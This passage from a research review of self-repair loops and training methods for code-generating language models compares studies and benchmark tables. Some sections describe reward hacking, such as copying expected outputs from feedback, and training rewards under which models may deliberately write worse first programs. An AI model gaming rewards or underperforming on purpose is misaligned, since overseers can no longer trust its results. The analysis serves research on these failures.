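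People sometimes hedged their critiques and GPT-4 never did, but Olausson and colleagues did not test whether hedging led to better repairs. One participant wrote that a program "appears to be" finding a shortest distance and that the task "probably" needed a different kind of algorithm. Such wording might help when the diagnosis is wrong, because the repairing model has more reason to consider other explanations than it would if the critique sounded certain. Testing this would require varying the wording while keeping the diagnosis the same.

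### Whether the bottleneck has moved

In 2023, models' main weakness seemed to be writing the feedback, as in most of the failed Self-Refine cases. If newer models write better critiques, they may now be limited more by how well they use them. FeedbackEval provides some evidence on this, because a critic that has seen the solution should seldom misdiagnose the fault. The table shows the percentage of programs repaired in one attempt, averaged over the five models.

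| Feedback | HumanEval | CoderEval | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided critique | 72.1 | 30.9 | 43.4 |
| Bare message | 79.6 | 36.1 | 43.5 |
| Critique by a model that saw the solution | 89.0 | 41.1 | 58.4 |
| That critique, the bare message, test results and pylint output together | 90.7 | 43.7 | 56.4 |

On HumanEval, better critiques removed more than half of the failures. But on CoderEval, whose tasks come from real projects and depend on the surrounding code, 59 per cent of repairs failed even though the critic had seen the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, adding the other feedback to that critique lowered the score slightly. Dai and colleagues think the extra text may have diluted the important part.

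The repair rate also depended on which model received the same critiques. Averaged over the three benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 repaired 68.7 per cent of programs with the solution-informed critiques, and GLM-4 repaired 58.9 per cent. After three rounds of such critiques, DeepSeek-R1 had fixed 99.4 per cent of the HumanEval programs but only 57.7 per cent of those from CoderEval.

These results suggest that models' ability to use feedback already seriously limits how well they repair code that depends on a larger project. They do not prove it, because GPT-4o-mini may have left something important out of its critiques even when it could see the solution. Writing feedback also still appears to be a problem, since unaided critiques were worse than none on two of the three benchmarks. None of these experiments used a 2026 frontier model to repair code.

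Repeating the human experiment could settle more of this, but the original design would no longer be enough. A new version would need programs that a current model gets wrong and people can still diagnose. The original participants had about an hour for five programs, most of them answers to introductory problems. Specialists would probably need much longer for problems that a frontier model can't solve, so bugs in a project whose maintainers know the code well might work better. The people and the model would need the same tools, and the people should not see the model's critiques before writing their own.

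Each failing program would also need at least four kinds of feedback: the bare message, the model's critique, a person's critique, and a critique that another programmer has used to fix the program. The last would measure how well the model can use good feedback. If it led to successful repairs 90 per cent of the time, and the model's own critiques did so 60 per cent of the time, writing feedback would still be the larger problem. If the figures were 62 and 60 per cent, better critiques would hardly help. A reasoning model may also ignore the critique and rely on its own diagnosis, so the experimenters would have to check whether each repair followed the critique.

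A repeat should also mix in unlabelled correct programs, since a critic that explains real faults well may still raise many false alarms.

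## Loops in which the model writes its own tests

Most programming requests come without tests. A model can write its own, run its program on them and repair whatever fails, as Reflexion does. Only the result of running the program is then external feedback, because the expected output depends on the model's own interpretation of the task.

### One misreading in two places

Suppose someone asks for a function that counts how many prices are at most a given budget. The model takes "at most" to mean "less than" and writes this program and test:

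```python
def affordable(prices, budget):
    return sum(p < budget for p in prices)

assert affordable([3, 5, 8], 5) == 1
```

Suppose a model is asked to count the prices within a budget, and it misreads "within" as "below" in both the program and the test. For prices of 3 and 5 and a budget of 5, the program returns 1 and the test expects 1, so the test passes and the loop stops with a wrong program. The right answer is 2, because a price of 5 is within a budget of 5. If the model makes the mistake only in the test, a correct program, which uses `<=`, returns 2 and fails, and the model may then break it by changing `<=` to `<`. The loop helps only when the mistake is in the program and not in the test, and when the test's input exposes the mistake. Prices of 3 and 8 with a budget of 5 would not expose it, because both readings give 1.

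Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often models catch their own mistakes with tests they write. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for three benchmarks, and the researchers kept programs that ran without crashing but gave some wrong answers. Each model then wrote tests for its own faulty programs. A test counted as catching the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the same conversation, after the faulty program, caught about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with 25 per cent for tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

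The difference seems to lie in the expected outputs. In many cases, tests written from the description alone were less likely to trigger the faulty behaviour than tests written with the code in view, yet they caught more faults. A model that had seen the code was more likely to choose an input that triggered the fault but record the wrong output as the expected one. Asking it to reason step by step, or to check its tests afterwards, did not eliminate the difference. Once the code was in the prompt, adding the task description raised detection by only about two percentage points.

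In a fresh conversation, the model can't see the code, but it can still misread the description the same way twice. That may be one reason its tests still missed three quarters of the faults. Another is that Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose faults that few of the benchmark's own tests exposed.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) shows how a model can rely on the code instead of the specification when judging a test. The model rejected a correct test on the grounds that the method "is expected to return -2", an expectation it had taken from the buggy code.

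Some test-writing tools repair a failing test until it agrees with the program. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted small faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects, choosing faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then had up to six turns to write a test that covered the change and passed. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 per cent of the tests enforced the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4 to 4.8 per cent revealed it, and all of these still failed after six turns, so an ordinary tool would discard them. The result follows largely from treating a passing test as a good one, but existing tools do the same. A developer who later fixes the fault will see the enforcing test fail and may conclude that the fix is wrong.

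### How often Reflexion's tests were wrong

To explain why Reflexion did worse on MBPP, Shinn and colleagues measured how often programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and how often programs that failed them were correct. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Score without loop | Score with Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed | Correct, among programs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
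| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 | 1.4 | 40 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 | 16.3 | 59 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0 | 68.0 | 13 | 37 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 | 16 | 51 |

They attribute the loop's poor results on MBPP in Python to a 16.3 per cent rate of false positives, in which wrong programs pass the model's tests. The loop stops as soon as the tests pass, so it submits these programs too early. They consider false alarms, in which correct programs fail the tests, less serious because the model may recognise that a test is wrong and leave the program alone.

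This explains why the loop fixed little on MBPP, but not why the score fell. A wrong first attempt that passes the tests stays wrong, but it would have been wrong without the loop too. The loop must therefore have broken correct programs to lower the score by three points, unless the first attempts happened to be worse in that run. False alarms were common enough for this to happen, since more than half of the programs that failed their tests were correct. If the model rewrote a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, the result would also count among the wrong programs that passed. The Rust results are consistent with this explanation. On MBPP in Rust, almost the same share of passing programs were wrong, but there were fewer false alarms, and the score rose.

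Poor tests can still be better than none. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and kept the written reflections, GPT-4 solved 52 per cent of the 50 hard Rust problems, four fewer problems than with no loop. Without test results to signal when to stop, the model kept editing programs that already worked. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the other evidence on intrinsic self-correction.

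### Feedback after the run and during it

The fullest study of such loops is by Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*. They tested four models from 2024, each of which wrote ten tests per problem from the description, and compared three kinds of feedback:

- a bare verdict that the program had failed its tests,
- the details of the failure, with the input, the expected output and the actual output,
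- a trace of the run, showing the values of the variables before and after each block of code, with no expected output and no verdict.

The trace comes from running the program, unlike the traces the model writes itself in Self-Debug. The model supplies only the input and has to judge from the recorded values whether the program does what the task requires.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved after two rounds, on HumanEval with its extended tests and on 450 competition problems from LiveCodeBench.

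| Benchmark and model | No loop | Verdict from own tests | Details from own tests | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-4o | 87.8 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| HumanEval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| HumanEval, Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 46.0 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.8 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 56.4 |
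| LiveCodeBench, Llama 3 70B | 30.2 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 30.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 35.8 | 34.7 | 32.0 | 36.4 |

On HumanEval, every model did worse after revising its programs in response to its own tests. The same kind of detailed feedback from the benchmark's tests raised the four scores by 2.4 to 7.9 points, so the models could use such feedback when it was right. Detailed feedback from self-written tests usually did more harm than a pass/fail verdict alone, probably because it gave the model a specific wrong answer to aim for. In one case, GPT-4o had written a correct function, but its test expected 1 where the specification required 4, and it rewrote the function to fit the test. When it was given only the execution trace, it left the function unchanged.

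Depending on the model, 85 to 90 per cent of individual tests had the right expected output on HumanEval, and 77 to 87 per cent did on MBPP. But one wrong test is enough to reject a correct program, and only 44 to 59 per cent of the ten-test suites contained no wrong output. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem instead of ten, the share of fully correct HumanEval suites fell from 59 to 48 per cent, because the extra tests covered more unusual cases, whose outputs the model more often got wrong.

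GPT-4o gained from its own tests on LiveCodeBench, mostly on problems of medium difficulty, where pass-or-fail verdicts alone raised its score from 33.1 to 40.0 per cent. Chen, Tao and colleagues explain that a failed test is more likely to indicate a real error when more of the programs are wrong. For example, if a suite rejected 80 per cent of wrong programs and 35 per cent of correct ones, about four in five rejections would be false alarms when 90 per cent of programs were correct, but only about one in four when 45 per cent were. But harder problems don't guarantee a gain. None of the other three models improved overall on LiveCodeBench with feedback from its own tests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 6.5 points when the feedback included details.

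Traces did less harm, but their benefits were small. On HumanEval, the gains were one problem in 164, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost three. On LiveCodeBench, the gains were between two and seven problems in 450. The study did not compare any of these loops with resampling, and resampling might have gained as much.

### An audit of loops that improve their tests

If the tests are the weak point, a loop might improve them before running them on the program. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) examined this idea in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, using 394 competition problems and two Qwen models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. Each problem came with programs that a contest site had accepted and others it had rejected. A good set of tests passes the accepted programs and fails the rejected ones.

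The models' expected outputs were much less accurate than on HumanEval. On a set of 114 problems, Liang and colleagues compared them with the outputs of accepted programs, using only inputs on which all the accepted programs agreed. The 7B model's outputs matched 27.8 per cent of the time and the 9B model's 50.1 per cent.

A common remedy is to discard the model's predicted output and run one accepted program to get the expected output. This removes the model's errors about outputs, but an input may still break the problem's rules, which makes its output meaningless. In the audit, one method produced more tests by mechanically altering the model's. On the 114 problems, judged by a single accepted program, the altered tests seemed to catch about 12 percentage points more of the faulty programs than the original tests did. When Liang and colleagues removed every test on which other accepted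 programs failed or disagreed, the gain shrank to about 2 points. Two doctoral students in software engineering read a sample of 300 removed inputs, and by their joint judgement an estimated 94 per cent of the removed inputs were invalid.

Resampling did better here too. Three independent requests for tests caught 6 to 19 points more faulty programs than mechanically altering tests did, with the same number of candidate tests. However, resampling used more computation because it called the model three times, while the mechanical method called it only once.

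Liang and colleagues tested a real feedback loop, in which the model saw which faulty programs each of its earlier tests had caught and wrote new tests over two more rounds. Compared with independent requests, the loop lowered the 7B model's score by 6.1 points and raised the 9B model's by 2.7. A placebo version kept the same prompts and the same amount of apparent progress but shuffled which test had caught which program. It lowered the 7B model's score by 6.2 points and raised the 9B model's by 3.2. Most of the effect therefore came from the format of the loop or the rough indication of progress it gave, not from the specific test results.

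On 138 further problems, real feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 points for the 7B model and 0.3 for the 9B. The 7B model's advantage disappeared when Liang and colleagues gave both versions the same number of usable tests. They call the question unresolved because they designed the placebo after seeing the first results and relaxed the rule for including problems in the later set. Their experiment was also on writing tests, whereas real test results did beat a placebo in İşcan's experiment on repairing programs.

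### Which false beliefs a run can correct

*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) separates beliefs about the programming language from beliefs about the task. In the paper's self-play training, a model invents problems, gets an answer key by running code, and learns from its own solutions that match the key. The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, already had some false beliefs about Python, such as that Python rounds 54.5 to 55, when it rounds to 54. The researchers planted other errors by fine-tuning, such as reading "at most" as "less than".

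Running code largely corrected the model's errors about Python. The rounding mistake appeared in 61 per cent of its answers to relevant questions before training and in 4 per cent after three rounds. In runs that never included such questions, the mistake still appeared in 37 and 56 per cent of answers.

When the model wrote both the problem and the program that produced the answer key, the planted misreading appeared in the key for all 1,302 problems that Chauhan and colleagues checked. After three rounds, the model gave the right answer at most 3 per cent of the time. That figure rose to between 23 and 58 per cent when the original model, without the planted error, wrote the program for the key. The paper acknowledges that the first result is almost true by construction, because running a program that contains a misreading cannot contradict that misreading. The second result is a best case,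 since in ordinary use nobody knows in advance which model is free of the error.

Training with a correct answer key did not always fix the model's mistakes. The model had also learned to count "the k-th smallest" from zero, and it did this so consistently that almost none of its answers matched the key. Training used only problems that the model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. After six rounds, it still made the mistake 96 per cent of the time.

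Correcting the model's reading of "at most" also had a side effect. In nearly every problem the model wrote, the list included the limit, so the corrections all taught it to count one more value. When the limit was absent, the model increasingly counted the next value above it, for example including 17 among the prices "at most 16". Chauhan and colleagues asked the model for problems without the limit in the list, and it produced none in 2,061 attempts. Sometimes it added a statement to the problem that the limit "does not count", which made its misreading correct. The same can happen in a loop where a model writes both the specification and the tests.

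This evidence comes from one small model with a planted error, and training a model differs from repairing a single program. But the same limit applies to a repair loop, because running the code can correct the model only if the result differs from the model's prediction.

### How much of the signal comes from outside

Running self-written tests gives a model good external feedback about crashes and contradictions, but poor feedback about misunderstandings of the task. To detect a crash, the model needs only a valid input, not the expected output. Models usually write valid inputs for simple problems, where Chen, Tao and colleagues found 2 to 9 per cent of inputs invalid. A failed test shows that the program and the test disagree, but not which one is wrong. A test can also pass because both contain the same mistake, such as a misreading of the task.

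Changing the form of the test only partly helps. The review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) distinguishes what a test can express from the evidence that the test is correct. A test that checks a property of the output doesn't need an exact expected answer, but a model that has misread "at most" will make the same mistake in the property.

The missing information has to come from someone who knows what the program is for. The review cites TiCoder, a system that asks the user for feedback to clarify the intended behaviour. For `affordable`, it would be enough to ask whether a price equal to the budget counts.

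## Training models to correct their own code

A model that reviews its code without seeing any test results may have learned how to review from test results during training. A training-time signal like this changes the model's weights and is no longer needed afterwards. A use-time signal is information about the particular program the model is working on. Several methods that train a model to revise its own code use a training-time signal but no use-time signal, including some whose developers describe the resulting ability as intrinsic.

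Training can also raise the final score just by making the first program better. To measure self-correction, researchers therefore have to report the scores of both the first and last programs.

### Revision as a learning problem

Most of these methods use reinforcement learning and treat the loop as a series of decisions. The state at turn *t* is everything in the conversation so far,

s_t = (x, y₁, o₁, …, y_{t−1}, o_{t−1}),

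where *x* is the problem, each *y* is an earlier program and each *o* is the feedback on it. The action is the next program, y_t, and the reward comes from running tests. Training makes the model more likely to write programs that led to high rewards.

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, applied this to Llama models on CodeContests, with up to three programs per problem. After a failure, the model sees the results of the public tests, which are the examples in the problem statement. Private tests, which it never sees, help determine the reward. Without them, the model could learn to copy expected outputs from the feedback into its next program, a simple case of reward hacking. The reward is

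- 1 if the final program passes every public and private test,
- −1 if it fails any of them,
- −0.2 for any reply that does not contain valid code.

A further penalty, β log(π/ρ), discourages the trained model π from drifting far from the original model ρ.

The table shows the percentage of CodeContests test problems solved with a budget of three programs, written either independently or as one attempt and up to two revisions.

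| Model | Independent programs | Revisions with test feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 |

Before training, revising worked about as well as resampling, in line with the comparisons at equal compute. After training, revising beat resampling by 6.3 points for the small model and 9.8 for the large one. The small model got worse at independent attempts, so its whole gain came from revising. The large model improved at both. These comparisons leave out the compute used for training, which took about 20 hours on 2,304 GPUs for the 70B model.

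RLEF helped less when the models could write 100 programs and submit ten, raising the 70B model's score from 50.3 to 54.5 per cent. Gehring and colleagues think reinforcement learning made the programs less varied, which matters more when there are many tries.

To check whether the trained models used the content of the feedback, the researchers replaced it with test results from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. Repairs became much less reliable, but the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly. This suggests the models responded to the irrelevant messages by trying a series of different programs.

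In another experiment, the 8B model received no public test results during training, only a request to try again. It always wrote three programs, and the tests still determined its reward. It solved 10.9 per cent of test problems, compared with 16.0 per cent for full RLEF and 10.5 per cent before training. A reward based on tests was therefore not enough to teach useful revision in this set-up.

However, the experiment removed both the test feedback and the rule that normally ends a conversation when a program passes the public tests. Without that rule, the model had to keep a correct program intact through two more requests. Gehring and colleagues also do not state whether the model received test results during evaluation, so the 5.1-point gap may combine the effects of feedback in training and in use.

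Imitation did not work either. Fine-tuning on some 314,000 successful conversations left both models slightly below their original test scores.

### Which attempt deserves the credit

A reward at the end of a conversation does not show which attempt helped. If the third program passes, the second may have been an important step or a wasted turn. RLEF handles this by training a second network to predict the eventual reward at each turn and comparing the actual reward with the prediction.

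Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, argue that code generation doesn't need this. Whether a program is correct depends on the problem and not on the attempts before it, so a perfect programmer could write the right answer from any state. Let R(x, y) be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. Compared with the best available choice, the value of writing *y* is

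A*(s, y) = R(x, y) − max R(x, y′),

where the maximum is over all possible programs *y*′. For a solvable problem this is 0 or −1, whatever the history. They call such a problem one-step recoverable. Their method, μCode, therefore replaces long-term planning with imitation of good programs:

1. The model attempts each problem over several turns, and the system records the programs and test results.
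2. A second model, the verifier, learns from the test outcomes to score programs.
3. For each problem, the verifier picks the best program from all those collected.
4. The first model learns to write that program from every state recorded for the problem, including states that follow a failure.

These steps repeat with the improved model. At inference time, the verifier can also choose among several candidates at each turn before the system runs the public tests.

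One-step recoverability is a property of the task. It means that a correct program is always possible as the next attempt, but the model still has to learn to write it. That may be harder after the model has seen a wrong program, as Verma's results on anchoring suggest.

The gains were modest. The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama models solved within three turns, with either one candidate per turn or the verifier choosing among five.

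| Model and method | MBPP, 1 candidate | MBPP, 5 candidates | HumanEval, 1 candidate | HumanEval, 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, untrained | 38.9 | 48.5 | 29.3 | 34.3 |
| 1B, μCode | 37.9 | 50.7 | 35.4 | 41.7 |
| 8B, untrained | 58.9 | 68.1 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| 8B, μCode | 62.3 | 68.8 | 57.9 | 62.2 |

The 1B model's reported 2.8-point gain on MBPP is relative to a rival training method that scored below the untrained model. Compared with the untrained model using the same search, the gain is 2.2 points. Choosing among five candidates improved MBPP scores more than training did.

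*MURPHY* (2025) gives credit to failed attempts that lead to successful revisions. It extends GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to one prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. The model writes eight programs for a problem. Each program that fails becomes part of a new prompt, together with its test results, and the model writes up to eight revisions of it. Rewards then pass back up this tree. Under the rule that worked best, the credit for a program *v* with revisions *u* is

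credit(v) = max(r(v), max credit(u)),

where *r* is the reward from the program's own tests, such as the share it passes. Suppose program A passes 20 per cent of the tests and one of its four revisions passes all of them, while the other three pass none. Program B passes 60 per cent, and its revisions pass 70, 60, 60 and 60 per cent. Program A gets a credit of 1 and B gets 0.7, so training favours A. An alternative rule averages a program's own reward with the mean reward of its revisions. It gives A about 0.23 and B about 0.61, reversing the preference.

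The maximum rule can reward luck, since only one of eight revisions has to be good. It also gives a failed program with a successful revision the same credit as a program that was right from the start. Yet the average rule did worse, by 10.4 points on HumanEval for OLMo 2 7B and by about one point for Qwen3 1.7B.

The next table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after MURPHY training. All models worked in a Reflexion-style loop with test feedback. "Later" means after three attempts on HumanEval and MBPP, and after five on LiveCodeBench.

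| Model and benchmark | Untrained: first attempt | Untrained: later | MURPHY: first attempt | MURPHY: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, HumanEval | 37.2 | 46.0 | 45.5 | 52.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MBPP | 19.9 | 29.6 | 29.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, HumanEval | 74.2 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MBPP | 43.5 | 53.9 | 44.7 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, HumanEval | 90.0 | 93.5 | 92.5 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, MBPP | 52.1 | 70.9 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
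| Qwen3 4B, LiveCodeBench (hard) | 10.8 | 19.2 | 14.3 | 24.3 |

MURPHY's largest reported gain over a competing method, 6.2 points for OLMo on HumanEval, is weak evidence that it taught the model to correct itself. The other two training methods made OLMo worse on that benchmark, so the strongest competitor was the untrained model. MURPHY improved OLMo's first attempts by 8.3 points, but later attempts added less than they had before training. Qwen3 1.7B's results on MBPP are much better evidence that a model learned to repair its code. Its first attempts improved by only 1.3 points, but the gain from later attempts rose from 10.5 to 17.3 points.

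### Learning to revise without test results

Unlike these three methods, SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't give the model test results after training. The model answers, receives a fixed request to reconsider, and answers again. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes SCoRe's training as having two stages. The first rewards a correct second answer and strongly penalises any change in how the model writes its first answer. The penalty is needed because a model rewarded for improvement can earn more by making its first answer worse. The second stage improves both answers together.

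When Cho and colleagues tried SCoRe on Qwen2.5 1.5B, training collapsed and the reward fell to zero. They trace this to the model's tendency to repeat its first answer. Of its wrong second answers, 93 per cent were nearly identical to the first, compared with 32 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Keeping the first answer from changing therefore kept the second from changing too. To test this explanation, they fine-tuned the small model to give two different answers before applying SCoRe, and training did not collapse.

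Their own method, CoCoS, drops the penalty and uses the reward

R = (r₂ − r₁) + γr₁,

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of unit tests that the first and second programs pass. With γ = 0 the reward is pure improvement, and the model often lowered r₁ on purpose. Cho and colleagues chose γ = 0.5, which simplifies to R = r₂ − 0.5r₁. This weakens the incentive to start badly but does not remove it. Two correct programs earn 0.5, while a program that fails every test followed by a correct one earns 1.

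The results show signs of this. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The untrained models had three worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | MBPP: untrained, first program | MBPP: CoCoS, first | MBPP: CoCoS, second | HumanEval: CoCoS, first | HumanEval: CoCoS, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.8 | 45.0 | 54.2 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.6 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 34.1 | 39.6 |
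| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 46.4 | 48.2 | 60.4 | 22.6 | 25.0 |

Llama was the weakest model before training, but afterwards it wrote the best first programs on MBPP and gained only 2.2 points from revising. The other two models' first programs barely improved, while their revisions added 9.2 and 12.2 points. Qwen and DeepSeek may have learned to write worse first programs than they could, leaving room to improve on the second attempt. Comparing them with the same models trained to succeed at the first attempt would help to test this.

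Qwen trained with CoCoS can still revise its code. On MBPP, it turned wrong programs into right ones on 11.0 per cent of problems and broke correct ones on 1.8 per cent. Without that training, the model fixed 1.4 per cent and broke 0.6 per cent when prompted to correct itself. Some of the fixes were small, such as changing a function's name to the one the tests expected.

### ReflexiCoder's first drafts and later rounds

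Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexiCoder*, trained Qwen3-8B to write its reasoning, a program, a review and a revised program in one continuous reply, with further reviews if necessary. Nothing runs the code in use. During training, the system ran every program in the reply against tests. A reply in the wrong format earned nothing, and one in the right format with *n* reviews earned

R = P(n) × (0.5T + E) + 1.

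P(n) stays at 1 for up to five reviews and then falls. T adds 1 if the final program passes every test, plus a smaller term that is positive when revisions pass more tests or keep a perfect program perfect. It is negative when revisions pass fewer tests or leave a faulty program no better. E rewards efficiency:

E = [1/n if the final program is good enough] + (r_n − r₀)/(max(1, n − 1) + ε),

where r₀ and r_n are the scores of the first and last programs and ε is a small constant.

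This formula has the same weakness as the CoCoS reward. If the model reviews its code once and ends with a correct program, E is 1 when the first program was already correct and almost 2 when it failed every test. The total reward is therefore higher when the first program fails, unless the bonus for keeping a perfect program is very large. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless say that training encourages correct first programs.

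They report results in two modes. "Single" removes the prompt that asks for reviews, and "multiple" includes it.

| Benchmark | Single (%) | Multiple (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 94.51 | 95.73 | 1.22 |
| BigCodeBench | 35.00 | 36.84 | 1.84 |
| LiveCodeBench | 52.21 | 54.12 | 1.91 |
| CodeForces | 37.34 | 37.68 | 0.34 |

The difference on HumanEval is two problems. On LiveCodeBench, the trained model's first-attempt score was already 14.46 points above Qwen3-8B's, so the reviews account for about an eighth of the total improvement. On CodeForces they account for about a fortieth. ReflexiCoder is mainly evidence that this kind of training produces better programs on the first try.

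Even the small differences do not cleanly measure self-correction, because the two modes use different prompts. The single score does not measure the first drafts a model writes before reviewing them, so a model that had learned to write weak first drafts when it expected a review could still do well in single mode. Comparing the first and last programs within the same reply would avoid this problem.

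The trained model almost always reviewed its code exactly once, whether the problem was easy or hard. The reward encourages this, since the 1/n term is largest for a single review. The model also used about 40 per cent fewer tokens than Qwen3-8B, including the review, so the extra accuracy did not come from longer replies.

### Predicting the output instead of running the program

A model could also predict what its program would print instead of running it. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, trained models to do this in two stages. For the first, they recorded real program runs line by line and had another model explain the records in plain language, which gave about 80 million training examples. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded the models for correctly predicting a program's output and for solving contest problems.

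In use, the model writes a program and predicts the program's output on each public test without seeing the expected output. It then sees the input, the expected output and its prediction, and either submits the program or revises it. It can write up to ten programs.

The main experiments used CWM, an open model whose earlier training included records of program runs. After further training, it correctly predicted the output of its own programs 80.2 per cent of the time on CodeContests and 86.5 per cent on LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 57.7 and 68.6 per cent for the published version. Gu and colleagues had found that models reading faulty code often predict what a correct program would print, and training seems to reduce that tendency considerably.

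| Method | CodeContests (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CWM trained to solve problems, no loop | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Loop with predicted outputs | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Loop with real outputs | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Predicted outputs thus gave about half the gain of real ones. The model in the loop differs slightly from the one in the first row because it was also trained to predict outputs. Its first programs on CodeContests were correct 57.8 per cent of the time, three points below the model trained only to solve problems. The loop fixed programs on 10.4 per cent of problems and broke correct ones on 5.0 per cent, so it repaired about 25 per cent of wrong programs and broke about 9 per cent of correct ones. If those rates held, the loop would stop helping once a model's first programs were right about 74 per cent of the time.

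The loop also used more computation than the single attempt. In another test by Maimon and colleagues, the model wrote ten programs independently and submitted the one it predicted would pass the most public tests. This did better than revising one program up to nine times. They suggest that the revising model explores too few alternatives, a problem that other studies also found in loops with real feedback.

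Training was essential. Without it, Qwen3-32B scored 10.6 points lower on CodeContests and 20.1 points lower on LiveCodeBench in the same loop than with a single attempt. It often mispredicted outputs and failed to use the feedback.

### Moving the feedback into training

ReflexiCoder received feedback from tests during training, though Jiang and colleagues describe its ability as "intrinsic" and "fully autonomous" and say that it removes the need for outside feedback in use. The table lists feedback during training and feedback in use separately for each method.

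| Method | Outside signal in training | Outside signal in use |
|---|---|---|
| RLEF, μCode, MURPHY | Test results | Results of supplied tests |
| SCoRe | Whether answers are correct | None |
| CoCoS, ReflexiCoder | Test results | None |
| Self-execution simulation | Records of real runs and test results | Expected outputs of supplied tests |

The results refute the claim that a model always needs outside feedback when it revises its work. CoCoS is the clearest case for code, because a model that could hardly correct itself when prompted learned to fix many more programs than it broke. But no method in the table taught a model to correct code entirely without an outside signal. Showing that this is possible would require a training reward based only on the model's own judgement. Such training can fail if the model's answer key contains the same mistake as its answers, as happened with the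 planted misreading in Chauhan and colleagues' experiment.

Self-execution simulation still depends on outside information, because whoever wrote the problem supplies the expected outputs. Training also cannot settle details that a request leaves open, such as which of two tied candidates a function should return. Most of these studies use contest problems, which specify such details, so their results probably understate how much feedback during use helps with ordinary requests. Even on contest problems, the same model scored 1.5 to 2.1 points higher with real execution outputs than with predicted ones.

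None of the rewards for revision gives a model credit for correctly reporting that its program is still wrong. In RLEF, admitting failure and confidently giving a wrong answer both earn −1. ReflexiCoder's reward likewise scores the programs but not the accuracy of the reviews. Under these rewards, a model can therefore get better at revising code without its verdicts becoming more accurate.

### How far the skill transfers

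Several of the trained models kept some of their gains on problems from other sources. RLEF trained only on CodeContests, yet when revisions were allowed, it raised the 8B model's score from 63.9 to 69.5 per cent on the extended HumanEval and from 60.5 to 63.1 on the extended MBPP. The 70B model's scores rose from 75.0 to 80.4 and from 70.2 to 72.2. For the 8B model, the advantage of revising over independent attempts also grew on both benchmarks. For the 70B model, that advantage on HumanEval was 1.8 points both before and after training, so its gain there came from better programming in general.

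CoCoS trained on MBPP, and its revisions added 2 to 6 points on HumanEval and on ODEX, another set of Python tasks. On HumanEval, that is only four to nine problems. Models trained to revise by imitating examples mostly showed little or no gain outside MBPP. μCode's results were mixed, and its 8B model did worse than the untrained one on HumanEval with a single candidate per turn.

The skill can also carry over to a different loop or to another model's code. A Qwen3 1.7B model trained with MURPHY on 1,000 synthetic problems kept a lead of 7 to 8 points over the untrained model on HumanEval in two loops other than Reflexion. The output predictor of Maimon and colleagues was 86.1 per cent accurate on programs written by another model, Qwen3-32B.

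All of these tests use short, self-contained programming problems, mostly in Python. Gehring and colleagues leave to future work larger tasks that a model must break into parts, and Maimon and colleagues do the same for whole repositories. The trained models are also small or date from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not show how much this training would improve a frontier model of 2026.

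## When passing the tests does not mean the code is right

Supplied tests were the most useful feedback in many of the experiments so far, but they can still mislead a self-repair loop. Suppose someone asks for a function that recognises leap years and supplies two tests:

```python
assert is_leap(2024)
assert not is_leap(2023)
```

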